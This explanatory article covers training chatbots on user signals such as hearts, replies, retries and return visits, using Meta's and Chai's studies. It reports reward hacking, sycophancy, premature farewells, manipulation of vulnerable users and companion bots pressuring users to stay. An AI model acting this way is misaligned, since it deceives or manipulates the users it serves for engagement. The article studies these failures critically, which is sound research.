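# Retention, follow-up sentiment and return visits as training signals for chatbots

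## What users' behaviour can tell a chatbot's trainers

A user signal is a recorded user action treated as evidence of the quality of a chatbot's response. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so companies train their chatbots further on judgments about which responses are good. These judgments first came from paid raters, and later also from other AI models. Companies can also train on user signals from their own logs, which show whether users click a heart or thumb icon, ask for a different answer, write back pleased or annoyed, or close the window, and whether they come back the next day or at all.

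### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model on example dialogues until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. Next, they show paid annotators two responses to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a conversation and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The chatbot being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

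The comparisons enter through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

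$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it puts it 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Since only the gap counts, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.7 means nothing by itself.

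User signals seldom come in pairs. A user sees one response and either replies or does not. For labels of this kind developers use binary cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a yes/no classifier. The model puts out $p$, the probability that the signal will occur, and the loss is

$$L = -\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

with $s = 1$ if the signal occurred and $s = 0$ if it did not. A prediction of 90% costs 0.11 when the user does reply and 2.30 when the user does not. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of how it trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use both losses side by side: Bradley-Terry for annotators' choices, cross-entropy for users' reactions and replies.

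The simpler loss doesn't control for differences between conversations. When an annotator compares two answers to the same message, the effects of that message cancel out. In the logs, each response comes from a different conversation, so a classifier can predict replies rather well by detecting that the user was saying goodnight, yet capture very little about which responses are good.

Once developers have a reward model, the easiest way to use it is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Pang, Roller and colleagues used this method with BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They sampled 20 candidates per turn and ranked them with classifiers they had trained on user signals.

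Developers can also train the chatbot on the highest-scoring answers, a procedure called rejection sampling, and how they select those answers matters. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set, while taking the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If the scores came from a classifier of user signals, the second rule would fill the training set with the kinds of conversation in which users react a lot regardless of the answer.

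Reinforcement learning goes further. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, over thousands of rounds. The reward model is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and enough optimisation will turn up responses that score well without being any good. This is reward hacking; Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare words because a quirk of the reward model happens to favour them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

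$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Developers estimate it by averaging $\log \pi_{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{original}}$ over responses from the new policy. A response that has become ten times as probable adds 2.3 to the sum before averaging, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each unit is penalised. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards a high score, but it doesn't make the score a better measure.

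### Why developers turn to their users

Paid comparisons are expensive, and they become less useful as the model changes because they work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, as a small one. Conversations with users accumulate through ordinary use. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, count them among the most abundant data that language models produce, but say developers typically discard them. The BlenderBot data alone contain 3.1 million chatbot messages from about half a year. Pang and colleagues argue for using such conversations because current users resemble future users more closely than hired workers do, and because their behaviour costs nothing extra to label.

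Annotators follow guidelines that researchers have written. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study in which Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that real users have goals and values that expert annotators often do not share. This is plausible, since an annotator who grades a letter to a landlord does not have to send it. But users' clicks are also proxies, as the same researchers concede, and Nie and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Meta's other products. They kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and gave user signals a supporting role, because they could control the quality of the comparisons, while the logs remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

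Annotators also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge how engaging the responses in each pair were. A reward model they trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair matched a single annotator's verdict on new pairs about 60% of the time, and 71% on those where all three agreed. Noise in the user logs should be compared with these figures, not with a perfect label.

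### Reactions and behaviour

An explicit reaction is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a heart, a thumb or a number of stars. An implicit signal is behaviour that the user does not mean as a rating, such as replying, leaving or returning. *Feedback by Design* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, but groups corrections with ratings, separate from clicks, skips and viewing time. Corrections fit better among the implicit signals, because a user who responds to a drafted letter with "no, the other landlord" mostly wants a better letter and is not trying to grade the draft. Researchers use the terms loosely, and Han and colleagues even call the heart implicit, although it is explicit if the distinction depends on the user's intention.

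Users give implicit signals before they type anything. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Ordinary chatbots don't have cameras on their users, so their trainers must rely on what users click, what they write and when they come back.

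### One conversation, from seconds to a month

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter demanding her deposit back. A log records what she does over the following weeks, and every entry has at least two explanations.

| Time after the response | What the log records | A good reason | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | She asks for a different answer to the same message (a retry) | The letter is fine and she wants a second version to choose from | The letter names the wrong sum |
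| Minutes | She sends another message (continuation) | She has her letter and moves on to the next step | The letter missed the point and she has to explain again |
| Minutes | The wording of that follow-up message: "Thanks, that's great" | The letter does the job | The letter cites a law that does not exist, and she cannot tell |
| The next day | She opens the chatbot again (a return visit) | The letter worked and she has another task | The landlord has picked the letter apart and she needs a new one |
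| A month | She is still an active user | The chatbot goes on saving her time | She no longer trusts herself to write a letter alone |

A lack of further messages is also hard to interpret. If a tenant sends nothing after the chatbot writes her a letter, the log looks the same whether she posted the letter or gave up and rang a friend.

Each signal also needs a cut-off before it can become a label. Nie and colleagues count a continuation only if the next message comes within ten minutes. Pang and colleagues count any next message, and in other versions of their experiment require a minimum number of words, on the theory that people write more when they are enjoying themselves. They acknowledge that a long reply may equally be an angry one. Over longer periods, companies usually report day-N retention, the share of new users who are active on the Nth day after first use. Han and colleagues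 instead count a user as retained if they are active at any point between days 8 and 14.

### Four properties of a signal

Han and colleagues suggest choosing signals that are plentiful, have a clear meaning, and correlate with long-term satisfaction, which they measure by retention. These criteria suited hearts, but they need two changes when retention is itself a candidate. Retention cannot be used to judge itself, and a return visit, unlike a heart, is not attached to a particular message. The revised criteria are how often the signal occurs, how closely it is tied to one response, how clear its meaning is, and how well it tracks benefit to the user.

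These signals differ greatly in how often they occur. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant. Continuation gives a label for every response, because the user either writes again or does not. Retention gives one label per user. A newcomer who receives 40 responses in the first week therefore supplies 40 continuation labels, one retention label and, on average, 0.04 hearts.

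The more time passes after a response, the harder it is to link a user's behaviour to it. A retry relates to one answer. By the next day, a tenant using the chatbot may have read thirty answers and had a phone call from her landlord. A developer who wants to train on her return must first work out which of those answers affected it, a problem known as credit assignment. The problem also arises within a single conversation. Pang and colleagues could not train a usable classifier to predict how many more messages a user would send in the rest of the conversation, although predicting from the very next message had worked.

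Researchers disagree most about how clearly users' behaviour shows what they think of a response, and their labels differ accordingly. Pang and colleagues mark a response as bad if the user says nothing more. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) count silence as no verdict, along with sarcasm, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) instead counts a user who carries on without correcting anything as mildly satisfied. Some follow-up messages are unambiguous, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example of a user who asked for a yes or a no, got a sentence, and complained that the instruction had been yes or no only.

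A signal's meaning also depends on the chatbot's purpose. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey that predates current chatbots, lists turns per session as something to minimise for systems that answer questions or carry out tasks, and to maximise for social chatbots. Microsoft's XiaoIce was a social chatbot with more than 230 skills, most of them for questions and tasks. Those skills could shorten its sessions, but Gao, Galley and Li defend them on the ground that a useful assistant strengthens its bond with users in the long run. A general-purpose assistant both drafts letters and keeps people company, so a higher number of turns can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the conversation.

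Benefit to the user is the hardest of the four to check, because the log does not record it. The tenant who is delighted with an invented law has sent a signal that is frequent, clear and easy to tie to a response, but she is worse off. Negative feedback can mislead too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines causes other than an unsatisfying response, including badly written prompts and refusals, and a refusal can be right even if it annoys the user. Developers also have to measure the link between a signal and benefit again after training. Lambert warns against taking proxies such as viewing time or a closed tab from the logs without asking how they will interact with later training. Happy messages may well go with good letters until a chatbot is trained on those messages, after which it produces whatever made users write them.

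## Training on explicit reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users gave Meta's assistant. They used the model's scores to train new versions of the assistant, then tested these against the old version in live use. The new versions received up to 28% more hearts, but they also started saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. This result is a baseline for subtler signals to improve on, though few of them are as easy to interpret as a heart.

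### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clear and linked to long-term satisfaction. They list three alternatives to the heart reaction but did not train on any of them. These are whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the user's follow-up message, and whether the user returns the next day.

Users give a heart to only about one response in a thousand, which makes hearts a strange choice if volume matters. The 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data represent some 100 million responses, and a chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic would have collected only 100. Other explicit reactions, such as thumbs and the star ratings on the Chai platform, are not necessarily much more common. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that programmers using a coding assistant at Google gave thumbs about 0.6% of the time.

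A heart usually means the user liked the response, although Han and colleagues warn that some feedback is adversarial. A missing heart is much weaker evidence that the user disliked it, because 999 in 1,000 responses don't get one, and those must include nearly all the good ones.

### Hearts and retention

To test the link with long-term satisfaction, Han and colleagues ran a regression on whether users were active at any point in days 8 to 14. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. For hearts, the model has the form

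$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,h$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user is active in that week, $h$ is the percentage of responses to which the user gave a heart, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated from the data. A rise of 10 percentage points in $h$ multiplies the odds by $e^{10b}$, which came out at 1.08. The same rise gave 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down.

For a user who would otherwise have an even chance of being active, these ratios mean a 51.9% chance with more hearts, 51.2% with more thumbs up and 48.2% with more thumbs down. The thumb down therefore predicts activity almost as well as the heart, but in the opposite direction, and retention alone gives little reason to prefer one signal to the other. A difference of ten percentage points is also 100 times the average rate of hearts, which is 0.1%.

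The regression does not show that hearts, or the responses that receive them, bring people back. Someone who has free evenings and likes to chat may click hearts this week and return next week whatever the assistant writes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives free time as an example of such a hidden trait. The paper reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who broadly agreed that companies should expect bias when they infer long-term effects from correlations in their logs. One example in the paper is a 21-month experiment that varied the amount of advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers compared the experimental result with estimates from methods that did not use the random assignment. Even with rich statistical controls, those methods often got the long-term effect wrong, and sometimes its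 direction.

Suppose the link is causal all the same. The most successful version of Meta's assistant raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, a gain of 0.028 percentage points. The regression would then predict that the odds of being active change by a factor of

$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002$$

For a user with a 50% chance of being retained, that raises the chance to about 50.005%, or one more retained user in every 18,600. An experiment with the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) would need well over a billion users in each arm to detect that difference.

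This estimate assumes that the regression holds for a change several hundred times smaller than 10 points, and that a heart gained through training is equal to one a user would have given anyway. It also starts from a 50% chance, where a given change in the odds moves the probability most, so any other starting point would make the effect smaller. How the new hearts are spread makes almost no difference to the total, which would be practically identical if 0.28% of users each gained 10 points and everyone else stayed the same.

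The estimate could still be far too low, because the new version may please many users more while only a few of them click the heart. In that case the developer cannot work out the size of the effect from the odds ratio for hearts, and has to compare retention between users of the old and new versions. Han and colleagues had such groups in their live test, but report no retention result for them in the main results or appendices. They list retention among the signals to explore in future.

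### Learning to predict a heart

The reward model, which Han and colleagues call P[Love], estimates the probability that a response will get a heart. They trained it with binary cross-entropy on a million conversations, 10% of which had hearts. At the natural rate, a million conversations would have included about a thousand with hearts, and a model that always predicted "no heart" would have been right 99.9% of the time. *Rare Events*, a statistics text, explains that when positive examples are this rare, further negative ones add little information. Developers therefore lose little by leaving most of the negative examples out.

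But this rebalancing inflates the scores. A model that has seen hearts on 10% of its examples will predict hearts about 10% of the time, a hundred times too often. The correction works on the odds:

$$\text{real odds} = \text{training odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of hearts in real use, 0.001, and $\tau$ is their share in the training data, 0.1. The odds of a heart on an average response are 1 to 999 in real use and 1 to 9 in the training data, so the fraction equals 9/999, or 1/111. A training score of 0.5 means odds of 1, and multiplying by 1/111 gives real odds of 1 to 111, a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%.

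A response with a score of 0.5 is therefore about nine times as likely as average to get a heart. A score of 0.1 corresponds to the average rate of 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to 7.5%. Developers can get the same result by subtracting $\log 111$, about 4.7, from the model's raw output before converting it to a probability. *Rare Events* credits this "prior correction" to the political scientists King and Zeng, who needed it to study wars between pairs of countries. Clicks on advertisements are also rare, and Facebook's engineers used an equivalent formula in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014).

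The formula assumes that the developers sampled at random from the responses with hearts and, separately, from those without. It no longer holds if they dropped, say, all the short conversations without hearts. The formula doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-N sampling selects the same response with or without it. It matters when developers forecast the share of live responses that will get hearts, or when they add the heart score to other scores.

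### How well the predictions held up

Han and colleagues first tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that were more recent than anything in the training data. Given one response that had received a heart and one that had not, it ranked the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with response length, so it had not simply learned to favour long answers.

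The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier trained on logs can do well by recognising the kind of conversation, whereas training needs a judgment between answers to the same message. The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen between two answers to the same prompt. They deleted one answer from each pair at random, labelled the other as accepted or rejected, and trained a yes/no classifier on the remaining answers. When they used it to choose between two answers to the same prompt, it was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap shrank as training went on and became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

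That helps anyone who has only unpaired labels, but the experiment leaves out the main difficulty with hearts, which is that the prompt itself can predict them. The researchers kept one answer from each pair at random, so every prompt was equally likely to end up with an accepted or a rejected answer. Recognising the prompt therefore didn't help the classifier, and it had to judge the answer. In Meta's logs, a user's warm farewell strongly predicts a heart, whatever the assistant writes back.

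Another test was closer to how developers would use the model. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier candidate versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 user prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of heart reactions it had produced in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. This may be the study's most useful result for developers, who could screen new versions before any user tries them. However, ten versions is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99.

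A correlation among past versions may not hold for a version trained to score well. Sigerson and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example from a workshop participant. A platform finds that activity at 7 days correlates with activity at 60 days, then starts sending a notification every 7 days. This raises activity at 7 days, but for a reason that was absent from the data behind the correlation.

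### The live test

For the live test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant. The reward for each weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version.

Their training method belongs to a family that *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes. One variant repeats rejection sampling in small steps, using the updated policy to generate each new round of responses.

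| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

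The reward model correctly predicted which version would gain more hearts, but somewhat overestimated the gains. Its average scores were 18% above the baseline for the moderate version and 33% above it for the aggressive version.

The moderate gain is uncertain. With a million prompts in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent, although one user can click a heart many times. If that clustering increased the variance by as little as 17%, the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive result would remain significant even if the variance were nearly nine times as large.

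Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative because only the gaps between such scores have meaning. If the helpfulness model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss on a typical response is therefore modest, though a few responses could still be very bad without changing the average much.

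Other developers cannot simply copy the weights. On the raw figures, the aggressive version gained 0.007 points on the heart score and lost 0.25 on helpfulness, and with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 the loss is far larger than the gain. The researchers presumably put the scores on a common scale before adding them, so a weight of 0.3 means little without that scale.

The assistant's tone changed most visibly, becoming more cheerful with more exclamation marks, while the length of its responses hardly changed. In reply to a user's thanks, the baseline response wished the user a wonderful rest of the day, while the response with the higher heart score wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people had also given the most hearts before. The test therefore supports hearts as a signal of friendliness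 in companionable conversations more than as a general measure of quality.

### Why the assistant said goodbye

The assistant also began to close conversations that users had not finished. In one of the researchers' examples, the user greets the assistant, and the response with the higher heart score says how nice it was to chat. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts were about half as likely as the baseline to end a response with a question.

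People often react at the end of a conversation, so the log can attach a reaction to the wrong message. Suppose the tenant reads her letter to the landlord and types "thank you". The assistant wishes her luck, and she clicks the heart under that last message. She is reacting to the letter, but the log attaches the heart to the farewell. Han and colleagues found that users generally give hearts as a closing note, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, notes that thanks also often come at the end of a successful exchange, and Nie and colleagues found that thumbs up clustered at the end of conversations with Meta's AI characters.

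By contrast, a question seldom gets a heart, even if the letter would be useless without the answer. If the assistant asks how large the deposit was, the tenant has to reply before she has anything to be grateful for. P[Love] scores each response only by its own chance of getting a heart, with no penalty for a farewell that cuts the conversation short. Training on that score will favour goodbyes over questions unless another part of the reward prevents it.

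Farewells probably account for only a small part of the additional hearts. Per million responses, the aggressive version wrote "bye" in about 20,800 more than the baseline did. Even if all of these responses had kept the doubled chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Farewells without "bye", such as "take care", would add some more, but most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A developer who removed the goodbyes might therefore keep most of the gain.

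Han and colleagues controlled the problem by trying several weights. The moderate version wrote "bye" more often than the baseline, but not repeatedly. An invented example shows why the weight matters. Suppose answering "hello" with a goodbye loses 0.3 points of helpfulness and gains 0.8 points on the heart score, measured on a common scale. With helpfulness weighted at 0.7, the loss lowers the total reward by 0.21. The gain adds 0.08 at the moderate heart-score weight and 0.24 at the aggressive one, so only the aggressive version learns to say goodbye.

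As a better remedy, the researchers suggest that future work optimise for hearts only among responses that score high on helpfulness. The method in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* allows such constraints, as a set of conditions that a response must satisfy. In a weighted sum, a high enough heart score can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A constraint prevents this, so the goodbye to a new arrival is excluded however many hearts it might attract. This works only as well as the helpfulness score does, since any response that the helpfulness model wrongly scores high will pass.

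### Refusals and pleasing mistakes

Training on hearts also works against justified refusals. Suppose the tenant asks the assistant to forge a receipt for her deposit. A refusal is unlikely to get a heart and may get a thumbs down, while a convincing forgery might well please her. The heart score therefore favours the forgery, and only the safety score weighs against it. Safety violations in the test rose from 11.4% at the baseline to 12.8% and 12.7% in the versions trained on hearts. This is consistent with the concern, but the increase was small and did not grow with the weight on hearts. *WildReward* (2026), which trained reward models on users' follow-up messages, dealt with the same problem by relabelling negative feedback when the refusal behind it was valid.

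Factual mistakes are harder to catch because people give hearts to answers they believe are correct. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true responses from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The tenant's cheerful letter could therefore score just as well if the law it cited were invented.

Users can even be more likely to approve of conversations that put them at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than the baseline. Users who give feedback are not a random sample, and the researchers acknowledge that some people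 may want to defer to a chatbot. Still, a model trained on these ratings would learn to produce more of what those users liked, whether or not it was harmful.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recounts that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that OpenAI named a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a contributing factor. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with simulated users that training on such approval can teach a model to manipulate the users who are most vulnerable to it.

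## Training on whether the user continues or asks for another answer

Han and colleagues considered rewarding Meta's assistant for keeping a conversation going, but did not try it. Chai Research had done so two years earlier in its app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on whether users kept talking, another on whether they asked for a different answer, and a third on both. They then followed new users for 30 days. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention.

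Learning from conversation length is an older idea. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), a model trained only on length became better at choosing responses than one trained on users' ratings, once it had more data. The test measured success by explicit positive feedback, so it did not show whether longer conversations also brought people back.

### How a conversation becomes labels

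Irvine and colleagues count a response as good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. In a conversation with $N$ responses, the user sends $N-i$ messages after response number $i$, so the label is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N-i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper's formula puts response $N-K+1$ in both classes, but the surrounding text shows that it belongs in the bad one. With $K=1$, a response is good if the user replies to it at all, so only the last response is bad. With $K=2$, the last two are bad.

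The retry label ignores what happens later. A response is bad if the user asks for another version of it at least once, and good otherwise. The combined label requires a response to pass both tests. Take a conversation with six responses, in which the user retried the third:

| Response | User messages after it | Continues, K=1 | Continues, K=2 | No retry | Both, K=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | good | good | good | good |
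| 2 | 4 | good | good | good | good |
| 3 | 3 | good | good | bad | bad |
| 4 | 2 | good | good | good | good |
| 5 | 1 | good | bad | good | bad |
| 6 | 0 | bad | bad | good | bad |

The combined label excludes responses that pass only one of the two tests. The third response passes the continuation test because the conversation went on, even though the user wanted to replace it. The sixth may have driven the user away, but it passes the retry test because people who give up on a chatbot don't necessarily ask for another version first.

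Both signals are plentiful. Chai Research reported on its blog that the app produced more than 70 million responses a day. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. Conversations averaged about 11 responses, so with $K=1$ roughly 9% of responses counted as bad.

Many conversations end for reasons unrelated to the last response, such as the user's train reaching their stop. Chai also limited free accounts to 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths had a spike at 70. The continuation label marks the last response as bad even when the limit cuts the conversation short.

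Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for $K$ and found that 2 worked better than 1, but higher values brought no further gain. This may be because half of the app's conversations had ten or fewer messages, counting both sides. With $K=8$, every response in those conversations is labelled bad, even those the user enjoyed.

### A small model choosing for a larger one

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). Irvine and colleagues had trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generated four responses to each message and a reward model selected one. The reward model, built on the much smaller 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, scored the responses using the recent conversation and selected the one most likely to earn a good label. Any improvement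 therefore came from selecting among responses the chatbot could already give.

Choosing this way removes some of the noise in the labels. If a user has just said goodnight, all four candidates have a poor chance of a reply, and only the differences between them affect the choice. But the training data still includes these goodnights, which may be one reason the reward model needed so many examples. Between 62,000 and 24 million examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length. A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5 points.

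The reward model also worked on a chatbot it wasn't built for. It lengthened conversations by about a third on Pygmalion, a differently trained version of GPT-J. A developer could therefore change the chatbot without immediately having to replace the reward model.

### The 30-day test

In the main experiment, Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to four groups. One group used the chatbot without a reward model, and the other three had reward models trained on the three labels. Each user stayed with the same system for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the group without a reward model.

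| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Of the three labels, continuation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Training on retries barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as training on continuation. Each additional 1% of length came with a 0.5% gain in retention under the continuation label, 1.8% under the combined label and 6.9% under the retry label. These ratios vary too much for length to be a dependable proxy for retention.

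Irvine and colleagues do not define their margins, so it is unclear how much of this could be chance. With groups of about 10,000 users, the margins could be 95% intervals only if a third of the baseline group were still active on day 30, which would be remarkably high for an entertainment app. They fit better as single standard errors, which would imply a baseline retention of around 12%. If so, the 95% interval is about 3.5% to 20.7% for the continuation label and 15.9% to 33.5% for the retry label.

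Those intervals overlap, but both results use the same baseline group, so chance variation in that group largely cancels out when the two labels are compared. The 12.6-point gap between the retry and continuation labels is then about three standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. The combined label's 5.6-point lead over the retry label is only about 1.3 standard errors. The test therefore gives good evidence that the retry label worked better than the continuation label, but not that adding continuation to retries helped.

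All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, but ranking them by length did not give the same order as ranking them by retention. This matters because Irvine and colleagues normally ran a shorter test first, usually of 12 hours, and gave a reward model a 30-day retention test only if it beat the previous best on length. In one such comparison, with 12 million training examples for each label, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51% and the retry label by 21%. The usual rule would have eliminated the retry label before anyone measured its effect on retention.

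The paper's abstract reports that a rise of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the reward model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

Chai's results also warrant caution because the company was measuring its own product and reported relative changes in retention without the underlying rates. The paper is also visibly a draft. It gives the advantage of $K=2$ over $K=1$ as "X%" and still contains a note reminding the writers to add a hypothesis. These oversights don't affect the 30-day figures, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper closely before its release.

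A few conversations are so long that they would dominate any measure of average conversation length, with 0.1% exceeding 5,000 messages, so the average in an appendix includes only conversations of at most 100 messages. If a reward model stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 150, that conversation would be excluded and the reported average would fall.

### Why longer conversations might not bring people back

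Irvine and colleagues do not explain the gap between length and retention. If the negative figures in the table mean what they appear to mean, the continuation label reduced retries slightly more than the retry label did. The table therefore does not support the obvious explanation, that users dislike having to retry and had to do so less often with the retry label.

A more likely explanation is that the two labels favour different responses. A chatbot can get a reply by being enjoyable to talk to, but also by ending on a cliffhanger, asking a question or saying something provocative. Pang and colleagues found that selecting for replies made BlenderBot's responses more controversial. These tactics may prolong a conversation without giving the user a reason to return the next day.

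Slightly lowering the chance that a conversation ends at each turn can make conversations much longer. If every response has the same chance of ending the conversation, an average of 11 responses implies a chance of 9.1%, and an average 23.6% longer implies 7.4%. The reward model has to prevent only about one ending in every 58 responses, so a hook that works occasionally could account for much of the gain.

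Some of the ways a chatbot can keep a user talking are unpleasant. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to chatbots on companion apps and collected 1,200 replies. Some chatbots suggested that they would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. The replies can't show how the companies trained their chatbots, but any such reply that delays the user's departure would be labelled good under $K=1$.

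*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of users who often had very long exchanges with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to express romantic interest. Either way, a continuation label would reward the chatbot's messages in these exchanges.

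Evidence from another company also shows that long conversations don't necessarily mean lasting use. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examined the complete logs of 2,000 people who had talked to Zo, a Microsoft social chatbot that predated large language models. People who had longer individual conversations tended to stop using Zo sooner. The researchers note that users who confided in Zo found a day later that it had retained nothing they had said. Chatbots with better memory may not have this problem, and the finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that an intense first conversation can lead to disappointment.

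### Star ratings and slow answers

Chai also asked users to rate some responses from one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. Irvine and colleagues trained three more reward models on the ratings, each with a different threshold for counting a response as good.

| Lowest rating that counted as good | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|
| Two stars | +8.7% (±2.5) |
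| Three stars | +9.8% (±2.6) |
| Four stars | +1.2% (±2.5) |

Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than aiming for four stars. Because users gave so many top ratings, the difference between three and four stars may reflect a user's habits more than the response, but one star probably means that something went wrong.

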